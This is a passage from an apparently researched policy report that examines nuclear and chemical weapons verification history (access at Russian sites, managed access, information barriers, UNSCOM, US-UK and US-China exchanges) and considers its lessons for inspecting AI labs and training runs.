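|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 89 | 11 |
| Naval fuel | 36 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories and plants | 127 | 93 |
| Total | 252 | 104 |

The closed buildings, which included the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, held hundreds of tonnes of material. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept them closed, citing national security and Russia's laws on state secrets. In September 1999 the Energy Department stopped signing new contracts at those four plants and at Sarov and Snezhinsk because it could not get into the buildings.

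The department's teams wanted to go inside to identify the material they were protecting, design a suitable system, and check that the Russians had installed it and were using it properly. Without that access, they could easily waste their efforts. At Tomsk-7, another closed site, a team did not verify what the material was and put security systems around material that thieves could hardly have used for a bomb. At Sarov, the Americans handed over equipment for the Russians to install in closed buildings. Reviewers found that security there had improved slightly but that the risk of theft remained high.

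In January 2000 the department began allowing substitutes for a visit. A Russian site could provide photographs and videotapes of a room before and after the work, let one American in to look at it, or have its director certify the work in writing. The department could accept a combination of these. It would not pay until it had received what the contract promised.

Such evidence can show that a new door was installed, but it shows much less about how the site runs day to day. A site director choosing the photographs would be unlikely to include problems like those GAO's auditors found at three of the nine sites they visited. One site had left a gate to its central storage facility open and unattended. At another, the guards did not react when the visitors set off the metal detectors. A third kept material in older, weaker containers while its bolted-down ones stood empty.

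Two years later little had changed. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) counted 133 buildings in the weapons complex, including central alarm stations. Americans had no access to 98 of them (74 per cent) and had finished work at only 14. The department had spent about $1 million on security for one building at Snezhinsk that it had never been able to enter. It had used video and photographs to assess part of another building there, but had not yet extended the method. Russian officials told the auditors that they would probably never admit Americans to the most sensitive areas.

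The two governments had signed an access agreement in September 2001, but it mainly set out procedures, such as which Americans could visit, how often and for how long. American and Russian officials said it did little to open new buildings and sometimes reduced access. The ministry used the agreement to keep out GAO auditors, who were not on the agreed list. Negotiators who want access to a particular room should therefore name both the room and the visitors in the agreement.

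Other parts of the Russian state were more open. The Russian Navy asked for help with its warhead sites, and by January 2003 the Americans had improved security at 33 of 36. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth 2016), a review of Hecker's book, reports that the navy admitted only a few Americans at first and required them to keep the work secret even from colleagues at their own laboratories. The Americans protected the information as if it were classified, although it was not.

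Russia's Defense Ministry accepted 123 kilometres of American fencing for its warhead storage sites. In 2002 it reported that it had put up about a third of the fencing, but it would not reveal where. Access was good at two chemical weapons stores where Americans were improving security. US officials told GAO that this was because Russia had already declared its stockpile under a treaty and let international inspectors visit.

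The Energy Department also proposed paying for a new central store at some weapons sites. The Russians would move material there from the old buildings, so Americans would need access only to the new store. GAO found that the department had agreed to this in principle for at least one site but had not reached a final agreement with the Russians. In 2007 GAO reported that Russia still denied access to two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material.

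### The decline of cooperation

The two governments had always wanted different things from the cooperation. Hecker recalls in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that Washington saw the Russian nuclear complex as an inheritance from hell, whereas Moscow hoped it would help build a modern economy. The Americans wanted to talk about locks and inventories, and the Russians wanted science and commercial nuclear energy. As Russia's finances recovered and relations worsened, the Russians needed American money less and became less patient with American visitors.

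Cooperation broke down after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014. The United States cut off work on nuclear energy, and Russia ended most of the work on nuclear security. Both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists and would not let them attend each other's conferences. In 2016 Russia suspended or ended three more nuclear agreements, though Roth judged the practical effect negligible because little work was being done under them.

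The break also ended Hecker's plan to edit his book with two former counterparts from the Russian laboratories. In 2015 they told him that political circumstances no longer allowed a joint edition. Their colleagues' articles had already passed a classification review, so Hecker could still print them.

American officials now know much less about the Russian sites they once helped to protect. A later GAO review, which HSToday summarised, found little specific information about current security because US staff can no longer visit. By the time cooperation ended, the sites had generally become better at maintaining their security systems, although the Americans still had some concerns. The four-country ban now normally keeps Russian citizens out of the American weapons laboratories too.

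### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Most of the Americans who entered Russian sites came to help rather than to look for violations. A site director who wanted new alarms had a reason to show them the weak points, and the usual penalty for refusing was the loss of a contract. An inspector checking a cap on AI training would have nothing to offer the lab, and a lab that had broken the cap would try hard to hide it. Russia kept most buildings in its weapons complex closed even to people who were paying to make them safer, so AI inspectors could face more resistance.

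But those buildings don't prove that a treaty inspector could never enter one, because Russia had made no binding promise to open them. It was more open at the chemical weapons sites, where it had made such a promise. The Joint Verification Experiment is a closer match for AI inspection, because its purpose was to check compliance and the access was mutual.

Money explains much of what happened after 1991. Sarov's scientists missed pay cheques and struggled to buy medicine, so $100,000 from Los Alamos was a large sum there. Nobody could buy access to a leading American or Chinese AI lab that way. The 1988 experiment is again the better guide, because the Soviet Union did not yet depend on American aid and admitted Americans to Semipalatinsk in return for access to Nevada. The United States and China could make the same kind of exchange.

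Each country had also built thousands of warheads by 1988, so a visitor who learned a detail of the other side's design could not have changed the balance of power by much. An AI lab may be only months ahead of its rival, and the rival could close that gap by learning a single training method. The nuclear laboratories also had decades of classification rules on what their staff must not discuss, which is how Younger knew what to cross out. An AI company that had only just adopted classified-level security would still be working out those rules. Mutual visits would be easiest to accept if the two countries' AI labs were about equally advanced, since neither would then have much to lose.

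The yield of a nuclear test was also unusually convenient to measure. A 150-kiloton explosion happens at one place and time and shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, and scientists can measure its yield without looking inside the bomb. The computing power used in a training run might serve as a similar measure, but a lab could split the run between several buildings or do some of it in secret, so an accurate reading at one site would not be enough.

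The Soviet and American scientists also had a long time to get to know each other, and six years passed between Reagan's proposal and the treaty's entry into force. AI researchers may have less time, and some Chinese researchers have reportedly been told to avoid travelling to the United States. But governments can start before they have a treaty. The 1988 experiment took place two years before ratification, and its results helped make ratification possible. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by measuring one training run at a lab in each country. Each host could choose an unimportant run, as long as it was large enough to test the method.

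## How inspectors check a secret object without seeing it

The scientists who measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 could do so from the rock around the bomb. Inspectors who want to know what is in a building or a sealed container have to get closer to what is being kept secret. Arms control negotiators have developed two main ways to allow this. Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them answer the agreed question. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

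### Managed access at a suspected weapons site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" in another member state. Inspectors can be sent to any facility, including one the state has never declared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure.

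Suppose a country suspects its neighbour of making nerve gas at a military research site with 20 buildings. It sends its reasons and a diagram of the site to the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The organisation must choose inspectors from other countries, although the accuser can name an observer. The neighbour learns which site they will inspect at least 12 hours before they land.

The host can object to the boundary the accuser has drawn and propose a wider one. The two sides may still be arguing about it when the inspectors reach the site, but the host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. A host that used all of that time could have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry to the site.

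The host could use that time to empty the site, so within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival it must start recording every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They can check departing vehicles, within limits, and take samples of air and soil, but they may not search people or private cars. This restriction matters little if the evidence is a chemical reactor, but it would matter a great deal if the evidence were a pocket-sized drive holding an AI model's weights.

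Before anyone goes in, the host gives the inspectors a map and points out the areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors write a plan of where they want to go, which the two sides negotiate. The host chooses which gates the inspectors use, and it can lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

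A host that doesn't want to open every building can offer random selective access, in which the two sides agree on how many buildings the inspectors may enter and the inspectors choose which ones. If they pick 5 of 20 buildings and only one contains nerve gas, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If production takes up four buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to about 72 per cent. The method is better at finding large operations than small ones, and it fails if the host can move the evidence after the inspectors have chosen.

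If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. If a room contains a secret radar, the host might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway, which could be enough to show that nobody was making chemicals there. The host may protect national security but may not use it as an excuse to hide a violation. But inspectors can't force their way in, so a host determined to cheat can still refuse access and accept the suspicion that follows.

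Nobody knows how well this would work against a hostile host. By 2020, 23 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory". A state that requested one would risk exposing its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

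### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The IAEA also uses managed access. According to the IAEA, inspectors working under its Additional Protocol can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice in some cases. A state can ask for managed access for reasons such as protecting commercial secrets or meeting safety rules.

The US version of the Additional Protocol took effect in January 2009. It contains the full model text plus a national security exclusion (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009, *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*). The United States can invoke the exclusion on its own, without giving the IAEA or any other country a reason. Under DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, an official who learns that a contractor's work falls under the protocol must either assess how inspectors could visit or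 send a written justification for keeping them out to an American treaty office, not to the IAEA.

The chemical treaty is stricter, because a host that denies inspectors access must try to provide other evidence. But the United States still conceded more than Russia and China, which left the inspectors' right of access out of their protocols.

All five recognised nuclear powers accepted their protocols voluntarily, largely to encourage other countries to do the same. Everyone already knew that the five had nuclear weapons, so an exclusion did much less harm than it would in an agreement on AI training.

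### Inside an information barrier

Bombs need much more highly enriched uranium than most power stations use. In 1980 six countries that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges began working out how the IAEA could check their plants without learning how the machines worked. One result was the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM), which *Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) describes as an early information barrier.

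An inspector uses CHEM on a pipe outside the centrifuge area. The instrument measures gamma rays from the gas in the pipe, calculates the enrichment and displays one of three messages: low-enriched uranium is confirmed, it is not confirmed, or the pipe seems to be empty. It does not display the enrichment level, because that might reveal commercial secrets, and it keeps no data after the session. Away from the plant, inspectors can test it on a pipe with known contents, using a password to make it display everything. The IAEA approved CHEM for unannounced inspections, and Los Alamos wrote operating procedures for plants in Japan and Britain.

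The laboratory later designed stronger barriers for plutonium from nuclear weapons. They work like this:

1. The host's staff put a sealed container among the detectors and close the shielded equipment, which blocks radio signals.
2. The detectors record the plutonium's gamma rays and neutrons in full detail.
3. A computer inside calculates properties such as the plutonium's mass and compares each with a threshold that both sides have agreed.
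4. The computer sends only the outcomes to a panel outside, where a green light means that the object passed and a red light means that it failed.
5. The system erases the measurements. If anyone opens it early, a separate circuit cuts the power, which also wipes the memory.

Close and his co-authors preferred this to a less precise detector, which might protect the secret but would give more wrong answers. MacArthur's *Information Barriers* (2000) recommended several moderately strong layers of protection instead of one very strong one, so that no single failure could release secret information. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) warned that even a fault message could carry secret data across the barrier. Even the film badge that an inspector wears to record radiation exposure could take a reading of the secret object.

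A green light doesn't prove that the container holds part of a warhead, because any lump of plutonium with the right properties would pass. Kane, Lemley and colleagues discuss instead comparing the object with a template, a stored measurement of a reference object. A match with a template made from a genuine warhead would be much stronger evidence. But somebody has to store the secret measurement, and the inspecting party has to believe the reference warhead was real.

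### How much a display can reveal

If a display can show *k* different results, each reading reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. The inspector sees only which of the *k* results came up, so the display can't carry more information than it takes to write that down. In the notation of information theory, if *S* is the secret and *R* is the displayed result:

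I(*S*; *R*) ≤ H(*R*) ≤ log₂ *k*

I(*S*; *R*) is the information the result gives about the secret, and H(*R*) is the inspector's average uncertainty about the result before seeing it. CHEM has three possible messages, so it reveals at most about 1.6 bits per reading. A panel of three red-or-green lights has eight possible patterns, so it reveals at most three bits. Readings often reveal much less. If an inspector is already 99 per cent sure that a single light will be green, a reading reveals only about 0.08 bits on average.

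The limit for *n* readings is *n* times as high, which becomes a problem if the inspectors can change the question between readings. Suppose they know an object contains at most four kilograms of plutonium and can choose the threshold each time. They could start at two kilograms and halve the remaining range with each answer. After ten readings they would know the mass to within about four grams. An agreement should therefore fix the thresholds in advance and limit the number of readings.

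This limit applies only to the display, not to stray radio signals or the time a measurement takes. CHEM, for example, stops as soon as it has enough data for a decision, so an inspector who times it might learn something about how close the enrichment was to the threshold. Counting bits also doesn't measure how much a secret matters, since the answer to one yes-or-no question may be what the host wants to hide.

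### Who supplies the instrument

The host must certify the instrument, which means confirming that it leaks no secrets. The inspecting party must authenticate it, which means confirming that its reports are true. If the host builds the instrument, the inspectors may suspect that it shows a pass whatever it measures. If the inspectors build it, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden recorder. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that each side typically wants to be the last to examine the instrument.

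Under New START, the US–Russian arms treaty of 2010, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it to the host 30 days in advance. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled building between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that such examinations give the host an excellent opportunity to tamper with the equipment. The treaty's radiation detectors only counted neutrons, so they could reveal few secrets, but inspectors could not learn very much from them either.

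After the equipment has measured a secret object, the host may treat the equipment as classified and refuse to let the inspectors examine it again. The host usually supplies the equipment. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explained that equipment must meet a nuclear site's own safety and security rules, whatever the treaty requires. The two sides also have to agree on acceptable error rates, because the host mainly wants to avoid a red light for an honest object, while the inspecting party mainly wants to avoid a green light for a false one.

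The usual remedy combines joint design with random choice, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron set it out in six steps. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspectors randomly pick one copy for the visit and at least one more to take apart in their own laboratory, where they have time to look for anything that doesn't match the design. Both sides test the first copy on site before using it. Spare copies stay under joint seal.

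Suppose the host brings four copies and has secretly rigged two. The inspectors use one and take another home, where they would certainly discover any tampering. They have a 50 per cent chance of taking home a rigged copy. The host cheats successfully only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home an honest one, which has a one in three chance of happening. If the host brought ten copies and the inspectors used one and took five home, the host's chance of success would be at most one in ten, however many copies it rigged.

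These odds hold only if nobody changes either copy after the inspectors choose. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, stressed that this is hard to guarantee for a large machine that stays in the host's building. They suggested building it from smaller modules, which inspectors could pick individually and carry home more easily. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret data, the inspecting party supply the software that runs on it, and each side bring its own equipment for reading the result.

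### Trials between the United States and Russia

In March 1994 the American and Russian energy ministers agreed to inspect each other's stores of plutonium from dismantled weapons by the end of the year. That summer, experts visited Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver, and Seversk, a site in Siberia, to plan the inspections. They could tour the stores, but the measurements they wanted might have revealed secrets such as a weapon component's shape and mass. The governments needed an agreement for cooperation to exchange such data. Talks on it stalled in 1995, and the inspections never took place.

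The United States, Russia and the IAEA then looked for a method that would not require inspectors to receive secret data. In September 1996 they launched the Trilateral Initiative to find out how the IAEA could monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons and make sure neither country used them in weapons again. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered four levels of ambition. The lowest was to accept only material in unclassified forms, and the highest was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose to accept secret objects without trying to prove that they came from warheads.

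An information barrier would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount of it. In planning its checks, the group assumed that a country could change the strategic balance by taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. If ten of a store's 1,000 containers were false, inspectors would need to test about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

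The group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. It had essentially agreed on arrangements for the first two stores, at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. But a separate US–Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away from the project, and Shea writes that the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors. The two administrations declared the work complete but never put it into practice.

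According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), the parties had still not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay for the inspections or when they could consider the material permanently out of military use. If the IAEA had supplied the instruments, the host countries would have examined them by undisclosed methods and might not have returned the ones they rejected. One unofficial estimate put the total cost at $10 million a year, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved these questions with more time, but political support ran out first.

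#### A weapon component at Los Alamos

On 16 August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, in front of a Russian delegation. Their information barrier tested six properties:

| Property | Condition for a green light |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | The detectors found its characteristic gamma rays |
| Isotopes | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
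| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 |
| Chemical form | No plutonium oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight groups of detectors differed from the average by more than 15 per cent |

The Americans first measured two unclassified samples with all the data on display. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. The Russians chose one of the unclassified samples for a second test in secure mode, to see whether it gave the same results. The Americans also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to get inside it.

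*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the scientists confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information. The mass threshold was well chosen, because the United States had already disclosed that all its pits contain at least 500 grams of plutonium. If the Russians believed that the object was an American pit, they learned nothing new from a green light for mass.

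But the Russians had not designed or built the system, and they had to take the Americans' word that the object was a pit. The demonstration was therefore better evidence that an information barrier could protect a secret than that a suspicious visitor would trust one. In June 2001, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* specified a simpler version for a Russian plutonium store, but the two governments never agreed on inspection rules for it.

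#### A baggage tag at Sarov

In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated their own barrier at the Sarov weapons laboratory. They had built it under a contract with the American laboratories, continuing work from the Trilateral Initiative. It had three lights, one each for the presence of plutonium, its isotopes and a mass above two kilograms. Unlike the Russians at Los Alamos, the American observers had discussed the design with the builders for years.

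The Americans were not allowed into the secure area. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how they sat in a conference room with a telephone and spent each afternoon watching a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and at one point they chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

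Someone could cheat by programming the system to work properly only during open tests. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the builders made this harder by using two computers. One controlled the system and had information on whether the object was classified. The other took the measurements and could not receive data from the first, so it could not treat classified objects differently.

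All the lights showed the correct results, and the system shut down when the operators opened a door or cut the power. But the Russians only imitated a secret object, by filling in the groove that marked a container as unclassified, and did not measure a real one. The laboratories had also made a plutonium sample exactly at the isotope and mass thresholds, which would have been the hardest test, but Kondratov's team lists no measurement of it.

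Luke, who worked at Livermore, concluded that adversaries can design such an instrument together, but only with a great deal of work. The designers were working on a narrow question and talked every month, but the project took far too long and many people left during it. By 2009, the initiative that needed the instrument had been over for seven years.

### The uranium at Y-12

Inspectors had more success at Y-12, the plant in Tennessee that makes uranium parts for American nuclear weapons. In 1993 the United States offered the IAEA ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium for inspection. The agency began inspecting the uranium at Y-12 in 1994, and Uribe et al. still listed the plant as open to IAEA inspectors in 2009.

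These inspections worked because the United States had set aside material that was no longer in a secret form. Inspectors could use ordinary methods without an information barrier, and staff could keep them away from the plant's weapons work. But the United States had chosen what to offer and could withdraw it at any time. Inspectors could confirm that ten tonnes of uranium was still in the store, but not how much more the country had or how it was using the rest.

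### Rehearsals with imaginary countries

In 2007 Britain and Norway began working together on how to verify that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. This let Britain take part without exposing its own warheads and showed its experts what the process was like for inspectors.

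The teams negotiated the rules and toured the site in December 2008, according to the UK government. In June 2009 the British followed an imaginary warhead through a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that this was also the first field test of two prototype information barriers that the countries had designed together. Work on barriers and managed access continued into the next decade. A country without nuclear weapons can evidently help to design and test such equipment, which matters if an international body is to use it. The exercise was much less useful as a test of secrecy, because nobody had a real weapon to protect.

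The United States and Britain ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011 as the fictional states of Tachonia and Avalonia. Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) describes how they negotiated which instruments to use, then the rules for using them, and finally sent monitors to watch the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed that the participants could easily lose confidence in the process. The two countries were close allies with nothing at stake, so real rivals would probably find it harder to recover from a misunderstanding.

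None of this warhead equipment has entered routine use, mainly because no treaty has required countries to let others verify that they have dismantled their warheads. CHEM and the inspections at Y-12, by contrast, fitted into existing IAEA arrangements. Mayhew describes a recurring problem in which governments won't pay for technical work until they want an agreement, and may lose interest in the agreement before the work is finished. The Sarov instrument partly avoided this problem because the laboratories kept working after their governments stopped negotiating, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate the instrument before using it.

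## How foreign access was lost: Britain, Iraq and China

Governments sometimes withdraw foreigners' access to secret work after years of allowing it. The United States cut off British scientists in 1946, although they had helped build its first atomic bombs. Iraq stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspectors in 1998, and an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999. Suspicion of spying contributed each time, but the evidence of spying varied widely.

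### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Britain had an early lead in work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a moderate amount of uranium-235, and by September 1941 the British government had become the first to decide to build one. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project and were reluctant to share, while wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant.

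In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. About two dozen scientists from Britain, including Frisch and Peierls, went to Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders also agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it. But Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement, and it was not carried out.

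According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), Senator Brien McMahon's bill for the control of atomic energy began as a freer and less secret plan than the army's, and it originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Manhattan Project's Montreal laboratory. Congress changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control". President Truman signed the final Act in August. It created the category of Restricted Data, which covered civilian as well as military work and made no exception for Britain, so American officials could no longer tell a British scientist about new research based on that scientist's own calculations.

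Congress's atomic energy committee learned of Britain's right of consent only in 1947, after the Act had passed. British ministers had relied on promises between leaders, which gave them no protection against a law.

Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947. A year later it gave up its right of consent and some of its uranium supply in return for limited technical information. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who told the Americans that Britain would build a bomb, was a Soviet spy. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had been at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to giving bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Brown writes that Fuchs's exposure ended any remaining hope of a joint programme. Britain tested its first bomb alone in 1952.

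The Americans therefore had good reason to worry about British security, and the Act may have kept some later work from Maclean. But it came too late to stop Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos that June. Nationality was a poor guide to loyalty, because Americans at Los Alamos, such as Theodore Hall, had also spied for the Soviet Union. Cutting Britain off also encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. Brown lists distrust of the United States among Britain's reasons for building its own, along with fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power.

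President Eisenhower thought the Act was unfair to allies, but a first revision in 1954 did little for Britain. American attitudes changed after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in late 1957. The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, signed in July 1958, allowed the two countries to exchange nuclear materials, technology and weapon designs. From 1962 to 1991 Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada.

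Britain met the law's test of substantial progress by spending more than a decade on work it could have shared and building the weapons that a secrecy law might be expected to discourage.

### AI labs with staff in London

The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) compared the June export order against Anthropic with nuclear controls and predicted that states and alliances would increasingly decide who could use the best models. The order made no exception for allies, so it treated British users much like Chinese ones. The British government lobbied for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Washington later reversed the order.

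In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute is a government body that tests the most advanced models, and leading labs had voluntarily let it do so before release. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

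Officials could change course within weeks because they had only made a request. A law would be much harder to undo, and it could divide companies as well as governments. Google DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and kept its headquarters there after Google bought it in 2014 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has announced London offices for 800 employees, and OpenAI plans to double its staff of 200 there (Shehadi, 2026, *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*).

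If Congress passed an AI version of the 1946 Act, Google's researchers in California might have to stop discussing new training methods with the London colleagues who helped invent them. Britain could respond by restricting what the London office sent to California. Google DeepMind agreed in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* to give the AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier models. But that promise would not override an American secrecy law, just as Roosevelt's promise to Churchill did not override the 1946 Act.

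Even temporary bans could do some of the same damage if they became frequent. Key (2026) warned that American companies might find it less worthwhile to hire in London. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the June order encourages allies to develop their own models. It reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Britain's leaders made a similar choice in 1947, when they decided to build their own atomic bomb.

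The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who point out that companies release AI models to the public, unlike nuclear weapons. Those companies have a commercial reason to oppose a broad ban on foreign access because they would lose foreign customers. They have less reason to defend foreigners' access to their training methods, which they don't sell.

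### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. They had their own helicopters, and an American U-2 spy plane took photographs for them. Iraq had accepted these terms after losing the war, and they gave the inspectors more power than a state would normally allow under a treaty.

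Iraqi officials soon began to obstruct the inspectors. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries taking uranium enrichment equipment away from a site. In September Iraqi forces kept 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The following July, Iraq refused to let inspectors into its agriculture ministry, calling the search a violation of its sovereignty. Inspectors waited outside for more than two weeks. A later team got in and found nothing, but nobody could be sure what had been there before.

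Iraq was hiding serious violations in those years. It claimed that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but in 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, for which the plant had produced germs. This made later claims about sovereignty and security much harder to believe.

The Iraqis also said that American inspectors were spies, and briefly expelled them in November 1997. At the end of October 1998 Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM. The inspectors left in mid-December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

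#### What the spying allegations established

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own purposes. The reports described two activities, one of which was UNSCOM's own secret monitoring of Iraqi communications, begun in 1996 to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this work and thought it was part of their job. The United States, Britain and Israel helped with equipment or analysis, so information collected for the UN also passed through national intelligence services.

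The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The United States used the devices for almost three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials anonymously confirmed the main points to reporters. In public, the administration denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government.

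There is strong public evidence that American intelligence exploited the inspections, but weaker evidence that the Americans used what they heard to choose bombing targets that December. Some former inspectors and analysts thought they did, because the targets included security units that UNSCOM had studied closely, but the United States had other ways of finding those units.

Iraq had therefore been right about some of the spying, though it had also used the accusation to keep inspectors away from evidence. It admitted no UN weapons inspectors for nearly four years, apart from IAEA staff making routine checks on declared nuclear material. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Iraq in November 2002, when an American invasion was already a serious threat.

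UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in less than four months and found no stockpiles of banned chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a 1,400-member team that the Pentagon and CIA organised to search the country afterwards, found only small remnants of old chemical weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its main stocks in 1991.

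By the late 1990s, Iraq no longer had large stocks of banned weapons to protect, but it turned inspectors away because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety and wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have such weapons. Inspectors who were refused entry couldn't distinguish these motives from an attempt to hide a violation.

### The American exchange with China

*Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) reports that American and Chinese officials had been discussing arms control since the early 1980s. In July 1994 the State Department's Robert Einhorn asked the Energy Department to establish scientific contacts with China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia then began working with Chinese nuclear institutes, including the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. The labs and institutes discussed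 how to verify arms control treaties and protect nuclear material from theft.

In July 1998 the United States and China demonstrated modern equipment for guarding nuclear material, controlling who could reach it and keeping accurate accounts of it. Because the demonstration took place at a research institute, the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, the Chinese could learn about the equipment without showing Americans how they protected their weapons sites. It was useful practice in working together, but it did not test whether China would let foreigners inspect anything secret.

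The exchange was already in political trouble. In June 1998 the House of Representatives had created a select committee, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, to investigate transfers of American technology to China. Its Republican and Democratic members unanimously approved a classified report that December and made 38 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee published a declassified version on 25 May 1999.

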